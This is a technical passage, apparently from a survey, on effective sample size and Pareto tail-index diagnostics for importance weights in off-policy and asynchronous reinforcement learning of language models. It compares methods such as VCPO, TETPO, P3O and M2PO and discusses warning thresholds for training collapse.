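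The formula also doesn't account for what the samples contain. It measures only how equal the weights are, so a batch of 512 copies of one response has an ESS of 512. *The Impact of On-Policy Parallelized Data Collection on Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks* (Mayor, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) describes ESS as measuring "the proportion of independent and high-quality samples" behind an update, but equal weights don't show that samples are independent or high-quality.

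Kong also ignores bias, which is risky when $n$ is small, as in a group of eight responses to one prompt. He also assumes that all samples come from one distribution, but an asynchronous batch in language model training may contain responses from several versions of the model. In one experiment with three sampling distributions, Elvira and colleagues found that the formula gave about a seventh of the true ESS. Taking a fixed number of samples from each distribution had made the importance sampling estimate more precise, but the formula didn't reflect this because it uses only the weights, which hadn't changed.

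### Alternatives

Elvira and colleagues suggest accounting for the function being averaged by replacing each weight $w_i$ with $|f_i|\,w_i$ in the ESS formula. Suppose the eight responses at the start all answer one prompt, exactly one is correct, and their gradients have similar lengths. GRPO gives the correct response an advantage seven times as large in magnitude as each of the others. The standard ESS is 3.4 whichever response is correct. If the correct response has weight 4.0, the modified ESS is 1.3, and that response supplies 88% of the total modified weight. If it has weight 0.2, the modified ESS is 4.0.

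This version needs no extra model computation if it uses only advantages, but it then ignores gradient lengths, which can differ considerably between responses. It suits the plain estimate better than the self-normalised one, for which Owen's results suggest using the difference between $f$ and its average.

Other alternatives still use only the weights. Martino, Elvira and Louzada (2016), in *Effective Sample Size for Importance Sampling based on discrepancy measures*, show that the standard formula measures how far the weights are from equal, using ordinary Euclidean distance. Other measures of inequality therefore give other versions of ESS:

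| Measure | Eight-response batch | Fraction of $n$ |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ESS | 3.4 | 42% |
| One divided by the largest share of the weight | 2.0 | 25% |
| Perplexity, the exponential of the entropy of the shares | 4.9 | 62% |
| $n$ times one minus the Gini coefficient | 3.95 | 49% |

In simulations by Martino and colleagues, the version based on the largest share came closest to the true ESS when the target and sampling distributions were far apart. The Gini version did well when they were close, and the standard formula was a reasonable compromise in between. When the second moment is infinite, Sanz-Alonso (2016), in *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size*, recommends a version based on KL divergence, which is equivalent to the perplexity. Each of these measures gives the same value for every reward and gradient coordinate.

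### Tokens, responses and groups

ESS can be computed from token ratios, response weights or the weights within one prompt's group. In *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy*, Fakoor, Aubry and colleagues (2026) compute it over all the response tokens in a batch. They note that response length alone does not lower this version. Huang and colleagues compute it over responses, using the full product of each response's token ratios.

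Token ESS and response ESS can differ enormously. In the earlier example where every token ratio is 1.045 or 0.955, the token ESS is about 99.8% of the number of tokens at any length. In a large enough batch, the response ESS is about 13% of the number of responses at 1,000 tokens and 0.004% at 5,000. A high token ESS means that the token ratios are nearly equal. It does not measure the bias that token ratios leave uncorrected. It also does not measure the number of independent pieces of evidence, since thousands of tokens may share one reward.

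Group ESS uses only the responses to one prompt, and it cannot show differences in total weight between prompts. Suppose the eight weights come from two prompts with four responses each:

| Set of responses | Total weight | ESS | Fraction of its size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A: 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 | 1.4 | 3.6 | 91% |
| Prompt B: 0.6, 0.8, 1.2, 4.0 | 6.6 | 2.4 | 59% |
| Both prompts | 8.0 | 3.4 | 42% |

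Both groups look better than the batch as a whole. Prompt A's weights are similar to one another but all small, so its responses have little influence on an average over the batch. Group ESS is the relevant measure if the training system normalises weights separately for each prompt, because each prompt then has the same total weight. Response ESS is more appropriate if the system averages response weights over the whole batch.

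### Why there is no universal threshold

The definition of ESS does not set a threshold below which an update becomes unreliable. The error bound of Agapiou and colleagues changes smoothly with ESS, and the acceptable error depends on the learning rate and on how noisy the gradient would be without weights. Huang and colleagues' estimate that gradient variance is inversely proportional to ESS requires gradients and weights to be only weakly correlated.

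Expressing ESS as a fraction rather than a count can also lead to different conclusions. Ten per cent of a 4,096-response batch is an ESS of about 410, which may be ample. In a group of eight, ESS can never fall below 12.5%, so a 10% threshold would never trigger a warning. The appropriate threshold also depends on the formula. Martino and colleagues studied when to resample in a particle filter, which is a different use of importance weights. Their simulations suggested a threshold of at least 50% of $n$ for the standard ESS but only 11% for the version based on the largest share.

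## Effective sample size in language model training runs

Theory sets no threshold for ESS, so its usefulness as a warning has to be judged from training runs. Several groups have logged ESS while a language model trained on old responses, and some have built training algorithms that respond when it falls. In some of these runs, ESS dropped shortly before training collapsed. It is less clear whether the drop caused the collapse or both resulted from the learner moving too far from the sampler.

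### ESS before a collapse

Huang and colleagues give the most detailed account of such a collapse, in the mathematics run mentioned earlier, which capped response weights at 8 and had a lag of up to ten optimiser steps. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on competition problems from the MATH dataset. Each batch held 16 responses to each of 32 prompts.

Response ESS declined gradually and then collapsed. The KL divergence between sampler and learner then spiked, and the training reward and accuracy on 500 held-out problems dropped sharply. The same sequence occurred when a smaller model, Qwen2-1.5B, trained on grade-school word problems (GSM8K) at a lag of up to 12 steps. On Countdown, the smaller model's accuracy fell almost to zero within about 50 steps. ESS stayed high in stable runs.

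Huang and colleagues found the cap of 8, which delayed collapse the longest, in a sweep of caps and masks on GSM8K with the smaller model. They limited either the response weight, the individual token ratios or the geometric mean of a response's token ratios. For each, they tried thresholds of 2 and 8, and either capped or masked values outside the allowed range. No setting reliably prevented collapse. Masking by response weight could discard nearly every response. Token-level limits were less brittle, but results depended heavily on the threshold.

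The sweep ran on A6000 graphics cards, which can produce unusually large engine mismatch. Huang and colleagues chose these cards as a stress test, noting that others had seen training collapse on them even without policy lag. The sweep therefore tested caps and masks under mismatch and lag together, so it cannot show which of the two caused the caps and masks to fail.

### Scaling the learning rate by ESS

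Huang and colleagues' method, variance-controlled policy optimisation (VCPO), takes smaller steps when ESS is low. A common rule of thumb for Adam, the family of optimisers they use, is that the learning rate can grow with the square root of the batch size. Replacing the batch size $B$ with ESS in this rule lowers the learning rate when a few responses dominate:

$$\eta_{\text{eff}} = \eta\,\sqrt{\frac{\text{ESS}/B}{\rho_{\text{on}}}}$$

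Here $\eta$ is the usual learning rate and $\rho_{\text{on}}$ is the ESS fraction of a batch with no policy lag. On MATH, $\rho_{\text{on}}$ was 1, so an ESS of 25% halves the learning rate and an ESS of 1% cuts it to a tenth. ESS cannot fall below one response, so with a batch of 512 the multiplier never drops below about 0.044, and a batch that depends entirely on one response still changes the model slightly.

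VCPO computes ESS from the uncapped weights, although its loss caps them at 8. Capping makes the weights more equal, so an ESS computed from capped weights would understate the concentration that the rule is meant to detect.

VCPO also replaces the usual baseline. For response $i$ with weight $w_i$, reward $R_i$ and gradient $g_i = \nabla \log \pi(y_i \mid x)$, the constant baseline that minimises the variance of the weighted gradient is

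$$b = \frac{\sum_i w_i^2\,\|g_i\|^2 R_i}{\sum_i w_i^2\,\|g_i\|^2}$$

Suppose the eight responses in the earlier batch, with weights from 0.2 to 4.0, have gradients of equal length, and only the last response is correct, with a reward of 1. An ordinary baseline, the mean reward of 0.125, gives the last response an advantage of 0.875. The new baseline is 16/18.98, or about 0.84, which reduces that advantage to 0.16, so the last response no longer dominates the update despite having half the total weight. Computing the new baseline requires the length of each response's gradient, which made training steps 19% slower and increased memory use by 14%.

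With both changes, training on old responses was about as accurate as fully synchronous training and used less computing time:

| Test | Maximum lag | Synchronous accuracy | VCPO accuracy | Synchronous GPU hours | VCPO GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 10 | 38.4% | 41.9% | 143 | 90 |
| MATH-500 | 10 | 72.0% | 71.6% | 134 | 93 |
| AIME 2025 | 2 | 26.7% | 27.8% | 420 | 169 |

In the AIME runs, named after a mathematics exam, the model called external tools and wrote up to 12,288 tokens per response. Huang and colleagues also raised the maximum lag to 128 steps with the 7-billion-parameter model. Training remained stable and matched the synchronous run, although raising the lag above ten steps did not speed it up further.

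### Step 11 in the Countdown experiments

Huang and colleagues weighted whole responses, while Li and colleagues, in their Countdown study, tested how long token ratios keep working as the sampler falls behind the learner. At each step, the sampler wrote eight responses of at most 377 tokens to each of 64 puzzles, and the learner made one update. The stale sampler kept its initial model weights for all 40 steps, so it fell one update further behind at each step. Li and colleagues ran each setting three times on Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters.

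To measure the damage, they also trained models on fresh responses at every step. Two such on-policy runs still end up slightly different, and the KL divergence between them served as a noise floor. They defined the deviation of any other run as its KL divergence from a matching on-policy run, divided by this floor. A deviation of 1 means the run is no further from on-policy training than on-policy runs are from each other.

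With token ratios capped at 2, the 1.7-billion-parameter model's deviation stayed close to the noise floor for the first ten steps. At step 11 the token ESS fell below one half, and the deviation began to rise, reaching 24 by step 20 and 152 by step 30. The final accuracy was 0.5%, down from 33.4% before training.

Under the normal model, the ESS fraction would fall to one half later than it actually did. For single tokens with an average divergence of $d$ nats, the normal model gives an ESS fraction of $e^{-2d}$, which equals one half at $d = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2$, or about 0.35. The language model reached that divergence at step 14. At the actual crossing, $d$ was only 0.15, where the formula gives an ESS fraction of 74%.

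The difference comes from a few tokens with very large ratios, as in the earlier example of rare tokens. In the smaller model at step 40, 11% of tokens had become less than half as likely, compared with 28% under a normal distribution with the same mean. Most tokens had barely changed, and a small number accounted for much of the drift. Estimating ESS from the average divergence would have delayed the warning by three steps, so computing it from the ratios themselves is better.

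### Resynchronising the sampler

Li and colleagues based a rule on the crossing, copying the learner's weights to the sampler when the token ESS falls below one half. They compute this ESS from the policy-lag part of each token ratio, which excludes engine mismatch. They check the ESS before the learner's update and copy the weights after it, so the batch that triggers the rule still changes the model.

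They tested the rule with capped token ratios and as part of a larger method, discrepancy-lag correction (DLC). DLC clips the policy-lag ratio and separately subtracts an estimate of the main error that engine mismatch introduces. The results for the 1.7-billion-parameter model are averages over three runs:

| Training method | Deviation at step 10 | Step 20 | Step 40 | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
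| Fresh responses at every step | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 57.6% |
| Capped token ratios | 1.4 | 23.8 | 115 | 0.5% |
| Capped token ratios, resynchronised | 0.8 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 36.6% |
| DLC, resynchronised | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 51.9% |

Each DLC run needed only one resynchronisation, at step 20, 35 or 36. The runs with capped token ratios needed two, four and five. One of the three capped runs still collapsed, which is why the average accuracy is low.

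Without resynchronisation, two of the three DLC runs ended with lower accuracy than the untrained model. Their deviation stayed at the noise floor, so these are the collapses mentioned earlier that divergence on the sampler's text did not reveal. In the trained models' own responses, about 90% of the divergence from the initial model came from tokens that the initial model gave a probability below 0.001. Before the collapses, this share was at most 14%. A sampler with the initial weights almost never writes such tokens, so reweighting its responses can do little to correct for them.

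The rule did not save time in this experiment. Copying the weights took only about a second, and a DLC step took 113 seconds, compared with 50 for on-policy training. Li and colleagues attribute part of the extra time to an unnecessary computation in their software. They kept the sampler stale on purpose to see what would fail. In production, engineers accept a stale sampler to keep the hardware busy.

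They also tried a more realistic arrangement in which the sampler received new weights after every step and lagged by at most four versions. The system regenerated any response whose own token ESS was below one half, which happened for 68 responses in 40 steps, or 0.3% of the total. In single runs, DLC reached 55.9% accuracy without this check and 55.3% with it, so the check made little difference at such a short lag.

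### Tempering the weights

Another way to raise a low ESS is to make the weights more equal. *Target-ESS Tempered Policy Optimization (TETPO)* (Mohajer Hamidi, Behdin and colleagues, 2026) raises every response weight in a prompt's group to a power $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. A power of 1 leaves the weights unchanged, and a power of 0 makes them all equal. ESS never rises as $\alpha$ increases, so a simple search can find the largest power that still meets a chosen target. The paper's experiments used a target of 85% of the group size.

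The earlier batch of eight has an ESS of 3.4, and its target would be 6.8. Raising the weights to a power of about 0.42 achieves this. It reduces the largest weight from 20 times the smallest to about 3.5 times, and its share of the total from 50% to 25%. If all eight weights had been similar, the power would have remained 1.

Tempered weights are correct for an intermediate policy between the sampler and the learner, with probabilities proportional to $\pi^{\alpha}\mu^{1-\alpha}$. A high ESS after tempering therefore means the batch gives a less noisy estimate for this intermediate policy. The estimate is biased for the learner, and more tempering moves the intermediate policy closer to the sampler.

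TETPO rescales the tempered weights to average one and then applies PPO's clipping with limits of 0.8 and 1.2. In the example, the largest weight becomes about 2.0. If the response with that weight has a positive advantage, clipping removes its gradient. Some responses may therefore contribute nothing to the update, even though the ESS target guarantees that the tempered weights are fairly equal.

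In tests on competition mathematics, Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues drew the lag of each response at random from 1 to 32 steps and trained every configuration with three random seeds. Across five benchmarks, a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters averaged 44.4% with TETPO and 42.3% with the best alternative. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct averaged 18.5% and 16.2%, respectively. These differences are several times the reported standard deviations across seeds, which were at most 0.6 points. The comparison did not include VCPO. It also did not include a fixed power applied to every group, which would show whether adapting to ESS matters.

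The recorded ratios were also inexact, because the software stored the probabilities computed before the sampler discarded unlikely tokens. Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues acknowledge that the ESS they controlled was an approximation. Their guarantees about the equality of the weights still hold, but the result about the intermediate policy does not strictly apply to these experiments.

### A cap that depends on the batch

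Fakoor and colleagues use token ESS to cap the weight on each token. Their method, P3O, comes from a 2019 algorithm for video games and simulated robots. P3O weights each token by $\min(r_t, e)$, where $e$ is the token ESS as a fraction of the batch, and adds a penalty of strength $1 - e$ on the divergence between learner and sampler. As the ratios become more unequal, the cap falls and the penalty grows. When every ratio is one, the cap has no effect, the penalty is zero and the update is the same as GRPO's.

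P3O's cap never exceeds one, so no token counts for more than it would in on-policy training. A batch with a token ESS of 95% has a cap of 0.95, while the fixed caps in the other studies here range from 2 to 8. P3O is thus much stricter even when ESS is high, and any benefit might come from this strictness instead of the adjustment to each batch. CISPO, which has a fixed cap and no such penalty, would be a natural comparison, but Fakoor and colleagues did not run it.

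The clearest result comes from Qwen3-8B-Base with a sampler running at 8-bit precision. GRPO and P3O both reached a training reward of about 0.55 at step 16. GRPO's reward was below its starting value from step 22 and below 0.1 from step 27, while P3O's stayed above 0.49 up to step 35. Neither method degraded on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. GRPO had no separate correction for engine mismatch in these runs, and each configuration ran only once. The experiment suggests that P3O can train through a mismatch that makes uncorrected GRPO fail, but it does not show that ESS is the best way to choose a cap.

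### Limiting the second moment

M2PO, which Zheng, Zhao and Chen introduced in 2025, masks individual tokens. As Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues describe it, the method squares each token's log ratio and removes the tokens with the largest squares until the average of the remaining squares falls below a threshold. Huang and colleagues used the recommended threshold of 0.04.

Limiting the average squared log ratio is close to limiting token ESS, because when log ratios are small, the second moment of the ratios is about one plus that average. A limit of 0.04 therefore keeps token ESS above roughly 96%, which is much stricter than the 50% threshold in the Countdown study. In a batch of 1,000 tokens, two that have each become 100 times as likely would exceed the limit, even if no other token's probability had changed.

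Reports of M2PO's performance conflict. In the TETPO experiments, it came second on the Qwen model, though its accuracy declined late in training. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) also treats M2PO as a strong baseline, which scored 1.4 points below the paper's own method on Qwen3-8B-Base. When Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2-1.5B on GSM8K with a lag of up to 12 steps, however, the share of tokens that M2PO kept fluctuated erratically, sometimes falling almost to zero, and training collapsed. Reducing the lag to 10 steps did not reliably help.

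Huang and colleagues suspect that M2PO performs poorly on batches that mix responses of different ages. This may not be the whole explanation. In the Countdown study, Li and colleagues ran M2PO once on an 8-billion-parameter model with the stale sampler, so all the responses in a batch had the same lag, and accuracy still fell from 35.4% to zero. However, they used a different optimiser and a lag that kept growing, so the two failures may have different causes.

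### Whether low ESS causes collapse

The argument for a causal role is that a few heavily weighted responses make the gradient noisy. A noisy update moves the learner in a partly random direction, which widens its gap from the sampler and makes the next batch of weights even more unequal. Li and colleagues describe a similar feedback loop, driven by the bias that remains after correction.

The order of events is weak evidence for this. ESS and KL divergence are both functions of the same log ratios, and response ESS reacts sooner. In the log-normal model, a batch of 512 responses has an ESS of roughly one at a divergence of about 3 nats. ESS is then close to its minimum, while the divergence can keep rising well beyond that point. Steady drift would therefore make ESS collapse before the divergence visibly spiked, even if ESS had no effect on training.

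Interventional experiments are more informative, but most change more than the noise. A lower learning rate reduces the effect of a noisy gradient but also slows the drift. In the Countdown runs with the smallest model, halving the learning rate roughly doubled the number of steps the learner took to move the same distance. Resynchronising the sampler removes all the accumulated lag, which reduces both the noise and the bias of token ratios.

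Huang and colleagues partly address this problem by comparing VCPO with a fixed learning rate a tenth of the usual one. That run was more stable and had an ESS similar to VCPO's, but it learned more slowly and ended with lower accuracy. A small fixed rate can therefore prevent a collapse, but adjusting the rate to ESS appears to sacrifice less accuracy. A run with the same average learning rate as VCPO, but not adjusted to ESS, would show how much using ESS contributes.

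VCPO's baseline provides better evidence that noise matters, because it reduces the variance of the gradient without changing how the weights or the learning rate are calculated. On MATH with a lag of up to ten steps, the baseline kept training stable without the learning-rate rule. This also shows that ESS doesn't fully explain stability, since a given batch has the same ESS whichever baseline the system uses.

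Other accounts of instability do not rely on a shortage of effective samples. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) traces collapse to drift in the later parts of responses with negative advantages, and stabilises training with a filter that uses no batch-wide second moment. *BAPO* (2025) reports that as training on older data became less stable, entropy (the variety in the model's choices) fell faster and more tokens were clipped. These signals may be symptoms of the same drift. None of these works tests whether they give an earlier or more reliable warning than ESS.

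The evidence is consistent with low ESS contributing to collapse when training uses response weights. There is stronger evidence that low ESS accompanies large drift, and that several ways of reducing drift or noise prevent collapse.

### False alarms and missed failures

A useful warning should appear before a run fails and should not appear in successful runs. None of these studies reports how often ESS falls below a given level in runs that go on to train normally (the false alarm rate). Huang and colleagues say that ESS falls shortly before the collapse, but they do not give a threshold or a typical number of steps between the two.

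In experiments by Piché and colleagues, one drop in ESS was probably a false alarm. When they took 16 optimiser steps on each batch of generated responses, ESS fell during training, but the model learned as well from each sample as it did with eight steps. With 32 steps, ESS fell further and training became slower and less stable. A threshold between the two ESS levels would have separated the 16-step and 32-step runs, but no one could have known where to set it before seeing the results.

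False alarms are also likely when the ESS is computed from different weights than the loss uses. In the Countdown runs with an 8-bit sampler and the smallest model, the log ratios of a long response summed to about 8.9 nats in magnitude. Under the log-normal model, the response ESS for a batch of such responses would be close to one. Yet training with token ratios, which never multiplies them together, stayed at the noise floor for all 40 steps, so response ESS is a poor warning for this kind of method.

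Long responses can lower the ESS even when there is no policy lag. For the tool-use runs, Huang and colleagues set $\rho_{\text{on}}$ to 0.55, so a batch with no lag had an effective size little more than half its nominal size. A threshold of one half would be close to triggering from the start of training. VCPO avoids this by comparing ESS with the reference value for the same system.

ESS can also miss a failure when the recorded probabilities are wrong. Fakoor and colleagues changed the sampler's temperature, which controls how random its choices are, but their software recorded the probabilities from before this change, so neither the ratios nor the ESS reflected it. At a temperature of 0.6, both GRPO and P3O collapsed soon after step 13. The Countdown run failed differently, because it collapsed even though the rule triggered resynchronisation whenever token ESS crossed the threshold.

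The evidence linking falling ESS to collapse comes from a few models and tasks. Huang and colleagues observed the link in two Qwen models trained on mathematics, Countdown and tool use. The step-11 result comes from three runs of one Qwen model on one puzzle. Even if a warning were correct in three out of three independent runs, the true false alarm rate could be as high as 63% at the 95% confidence level. TETPO's tests with a Llama model go beyond Qwen, but they compare final accuracies and do not test whether ESS predicts failure.

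Li and colleagues also ran several methods once each on the 8-billion-parameter model. Capped token ratios reached 51.0% accuracy after 40 steps without resynchronisation and 50.4% with it, so the rule that rescued most of the smaller model's runs made no clear difference here. VCPO reached 42.6%, but this was not an exact replication because it scaled the learning rate using capped weights, whereas Huang and colleagues use uncapped ones.

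### Learned preference rewards

All the ESS measurements described here come from tasks whose answers are checked automatically. Piché and colleagues cite *Asynchronous RLHF* (Noukhovitch et al., 2024), a study of lag in preference training, for the findings that too much lag makes learning less effective and that methods such as DPO tolerate old data better. Neither finding shows whether a falling ESS gives advance warning when the reward comes from a model of human preferences.

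The appropriate ESS threshold might be different for a learned reward than for a checker. A checker often gives every response to a prompt the same score, in which case GRPO's advantages are all zero and that group's weights do not matter. A learned reward model usually gives each response a slightly different score, so almost every group affects the update. The learner may also find responses that the reward model scores too highly. ESS would fall if the learner moved quickly towards them, but it would also fall if the learner moved just as quickly towards responses that people prefer.

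## Tail-index diagnostics for heavy-tailed weights

ESS describes only the weights in one batch, so a batch that misses the rare large weights has a high ESS even if the variance of the weights is infinite. The tail index k measures how slowly the probability of very large weights falls, so estimating it gives some indication of the weights the batch missed. Statisticians developed the standard estimate, k-hat, and the thresholds for acting on it mainly for samples of thousands from continuous distributions. But a training batch may hold only a few hundred responses, and response weights normally have an upper limit, which rules out infinite variance.

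### The generalized Pareto approximation

Take a high threshold $u$ and consider only the weights above it. Pickands and, separately, Balkema and de Haan showed in the 1970s that for most textbook distributions the excess over a high enough threshold approximately follows a generalized Pareto distribution:

$$P(W - u > y \mid W > u) \approx \left(1 + \frac{k\,y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/k}$$

Here $\sigma$ sets the scale of the excesses and $k$ the shape of the tail. At $k = 0$ the formula becomes the exponential $e^{-y/\sigma}$. If $k$ is negative, the weights have an upper limit at $u + \sigma/|k|$. If $k$ is positive, the probability of a weight above $w$ falls roughly as $w^{-1/k}$ for large $w$. Doubling $w$ then divides this probability by four when $k$ is 1/2, but only by two when $k$ is 1.

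The value of $k$ determines which moments exist. The $p$-th moment of the weights is $\int p\,w^{p-1}\,P(W > w)\,dw$, and with a power-law tail the integrand behaves like $w^{p-1-1/k}$. The integral is finite only if $p < 1/k$. The mean needs $p = 1$ and the variance $p = 2$, which gives three ranges:

| Tail index | Mean | Variance | Error of a plain weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k$ below 1/2 | Finite | Finite | Shrinks as $n^{-1/2}$ |
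| $k$ from 1/2 to 1 | Finite | Infinite | Shrinks more slowly, as $n^{-(1-k)}$ above 1/2 |
| $k$ of 1 or more | Not finite | Not finite | Does not settle |

Halving the error takes four times as many samples when $k$ is below 1/2, about ten times as many when $k$ is 0.7 and about 1,000 times as many when $k$ is 0.9. Importance weights have mean one when the support condition holds, so their true $k$ cannot exceed 1. An estimate above 1 means the observed weights look like a sample from a distribution with no mean.

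### From a test to a continuous measure

The oldest common estimate of $k$ is Hill's, from 1975. It averages the logarithm of each large weight divided by the threshold:

$$\hat{k}_{\text{Hill}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \log\frac{w_i}{u}$$

where the $w_i$ are the $M$ weights above $u$. This average is always positive, so it cannot identify a tail with an upper limit. Monahan used it in 1993 to test whether a set of weights has finite variance. Koopman, Shephard and Creal developed another such test in 2009, fitting $\sigma$ and $k$ together by maximum likelihood and asking whether $k$ is below 1/2. They chose the threshold by plotting the estimates for many thresholds, which requires a person to look at the plot.

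A 2017 preprint of *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* rejects that step as impractical for automated use. It also argues that the value of $k$ is more informative than knowing only whether the variance is finite. In a finite sample, accuracy declines gradually as $k$ rises past 1/2.

Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues set out the current procedure in the 2024 journal version of *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*. For $n$ weights it has four steps:

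1. Sort the weights and take the $M$ largest, where $M$ is the smaller of $n/5$ and $3\sqrt{n}$, rounded down. The next-largest weight is the threshold $u$.
2. Fit $\sigma$ and $k$ to the $M$ excesses, using a fast approximate Bayesian method by Zhang and Stephens.
3. Pull the fitted value towards 0.5 by replacing it with $(M\hat{k} + 5)/(M + 10)$, as if ten further tail weights had pointed to 0.5.
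4. Compare the result with a threshold that depends on $n$.

For $n$ up to 225, the rule for $M$ uses a fifth of the weights. Beyond that, the number of weights in the tail keeps growing, but their share of the sample shrinks, as the theory requires. Multiplying every weight by the same constant leaves k-hat unchanged, so normalising the weights over the batch does not affect it. Capping the weights does change k-hat, because it removes the tail that k-hat is meant to measure.

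### An example with infinite variance

Suppose the target is an exponential distribution with rate 1/3 and the sampler is an exponential distribution with rate 1. The target's values average 3 and the sampler's average 1. The weight of a value $x$ is

$$w(x) = \frac{\tfrac{1}{3}e^{-x/3}}{e^{-x}} = \tfrac{1}{3}\,e^{2x/3}$$

This exceeds $t$ when $x$ is greater than $\tfrac{3}{2}\ln(3t)$. Under the sampler, that has probability

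$$P(w > t) = (3t)^{-3/2} \qquad \text{for } t \ge \tfrac{1}{3}$$

Matching the exponent to $-1/k$ gives $k = 2/3$, so the weights have mean one but infinite variance. About one sample in 1,000 has a weight above 33, and on average these samples account for 10% of the total weight. About one in a million has a weight above 3,333, and these account for 1% on average. A sample 1,000 times as large has an ESS only about 100 times as large, so the ESS fraction keeps falling as the sample grows.

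The 2017 preprint reverses the two rates, giving 1 for the target and 1/3 for the sampler. The weight would then be $3e^{-2x/3}$, which never exceeds 3 and so has finite variance. The journal version uses a target with mean 1 and a sampler with mean 1/3, which again gives $k = 2/3$. In its simulations with 100,000 draws, k-hat averaged 0.67. The preprint's plots show that plain weighted estimates still jump by large amounts at that sample size.

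### The thresholds

Vehtari and colleagues allow values above 1/2, even though the raw weights then have infinite variance, because their method does not average the raw weights. It replaces the $M$ largest weights with evenly spaced quantiles of the fitted distribution, which keeps the variance finite but adds some bias.

For $k$ between about 1/2 and 1, the error of the smoothed estimate shrinks roughly as $n^{k-1}$. Requiring this factor to be at most 0.1 gives a minimum sample size, and solving for $k$ turns that into a threshold:

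$$n \ge 10^{1/(1-k)} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad k \le 1 - \frac{1}{\log_{10} n}$$

The minimum sample size is 100 at $k = 0.5$, about 2,200 at 0.7 and 100,000 at 0.8. Above 0.7, bias dominates the error at any sample size, and the usual estimates of the error become too low. The journal version therefore sets the warning threshold for k-hat at $\min(1 - 1/\log_{10} n,\ 0.7)$. The preprint used 0.7 for every sample size, which is too high for samples below about 2,000.

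The 10% rule is a convention, but it did well in a practical test. Vehtari and colleagues fitted regression models for 105 proteins and used importance weights to predict how each model would perform if fitted without a given tumour sample. They then refitted the models without that sample to check the predictions. The estimated errors were accurate only when k-hat was below 0.7.

The same rule of thumb also gives an approximate ESS of $n/10^{k/(1-k)}$, which equals ten at the sample-size threshold for any $n$. A batch of 512 responses can therefore have a k-hat just below the threshold and an ESS of only about ten, which would count as a serious problem under most of the training methods described earlier.

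The thresholds also assume smoothed weights, and raw weights need larger samples when $k$ is high. Evidence is mixed on whether smoothing can replace caps. *Exploring Pareto smoothing in sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) found little benefit in most settings where an algorithm reweights repeatedly, and *Post-stratified importance sampling* (2026) generally achieved lower error on benchmark tasks from the journal version.

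### Batches of 8, 64 and 512 responses

The number of tail weights, $M$, limits the precision of any estimate of $k$. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) gives the large-sample standard error of the maximum likelihood estimate as $(1+k)/\sqrt{M}$. The method of Zhang and Stephens has similar precision.

| Responses | Tail weights $M$ | Standard error at $k = 0.5$ | Warning threshold |
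|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | No usable fit | None |
| 64 | 12 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| 512 | 67 | 0.18 | 0.63 |
| 2,048 | 135 | 0.13 | 0.70 |

A group of eight leaves only one tail weight for estimating two parameters. In the earlier batch with weights from 0.2 to 4.0, the threshold is 1.2 and the only excess is 2.8. The best-fitting $\sigma$ is then exactly 2.8 for any assumed $k$. If the largest weight were 2,801.2, the best-fitting $\sigma$ would be 2,800, and the relative fit of different values of $k$ would not change. One excess therefore contains no information about $k$. The formula for the $k$ threshold applies only to samples of at least ten, and for eight it would give −0.11. A system that computes advantages within groups of eight therefore cannot run this diagnostic on each group.

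With 64 responses, the procedure estimates $k$ by averaging the fitted value with 0.5, giving 0.5 a weight of 45%. Since 0.5 is above the warning threshold of 0.45, this adjustment makes warnings more likely, and a fitted value of 0.40 is enough to trigger one. If the true $k$ were 0.2, a harmless value, more than a quarter of batches would still produce a warning.

At 512 responses, the data supply 87% of the estimate, but under the normal approximation, about one batch in eight would still produce a false warning if the true $k$ were 0.45, and about one in four would produce no warning if it were 0.8. A single reading near the threshold is therefore weak evidence. A value that stays high over many batches would be more convincing.

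Pooling batches reduces the noise in the tail-index estimate. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports response ESS over blocks of eight minibatches with 2,048 responses in total, which would be enough for a reasonable tail fit. But if the learner changes between minibatches, the pooled weights come from several distributions. The one with the heaviest tail then tends to determine the estimate, so one bad minibatch could make the whole block look unreliable.

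### Response weights have an upper limit

A language model has a finite vocabulary, and training systems limit response length, so the number of possible responses is finite. If the sampler gives positive probability to every response the learner can generate, the weights have a maximum. All their moments, including the variance, are then finite, and no positive value of $k$ can be correct for the far end of the tail. The theorem that justifies the fit does not apply there either, because a distribution that puts positive probability on its largest value has no generalized Pareto limit.

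This objection rules out one interpretation of k-hat, but the upper limit on the weights may be far too high to matter in practice. In the example where every token ratio is 1.045 or 0.955, the largest possible weight of a 1,000-token response is $1.045^{1000}$, or about $10^{19}$, while the largest weight in a batch of 512 would typically be about 28. An average over such a batch therefore behaves as if the weights had no upper limit.

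Vehtari and colleagues tested k-hat in a comparable case. Their target was a normal distribution and their sampler was a Student-t distribution with slightly heavier tails, which guarantees that the weights have an upper limit and finite variance. They drew 10,000 samples and raised the number of dimensions from 1 to 1,024. By 128 dimensions, all but a few samples had weights of practically zero. By 512, the error shrank with sample size $n$ at a rate of roughly $n^{-1/4}$ instead of $n^{-1/2}$. k-hat rose above 0.7 as the estimates deteriorated, although the true $k$ was negative throughout. At 1,024 dimensions, the upper limit on the weights was about $2 \times 10^{77}$, far above any weight they observed.

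The estimate can also change with the sample size while the distribution stays the same. In one-dimensional tests, three pairs of target and sampler gave k-hat values of 0.66, 0.66 and 0.64 with 100 samples, and 0.66, 0.47 and −0.28 with 100,000. The weights in the third pair have no upper limit, because the target has slightly heavier tails than the sampler, and the true $k$ is 1/8. But across the range that 100,000 samples normally reach, the largest weights level off at about 40, which looks like an upper limit. They start to grow again only much further out.

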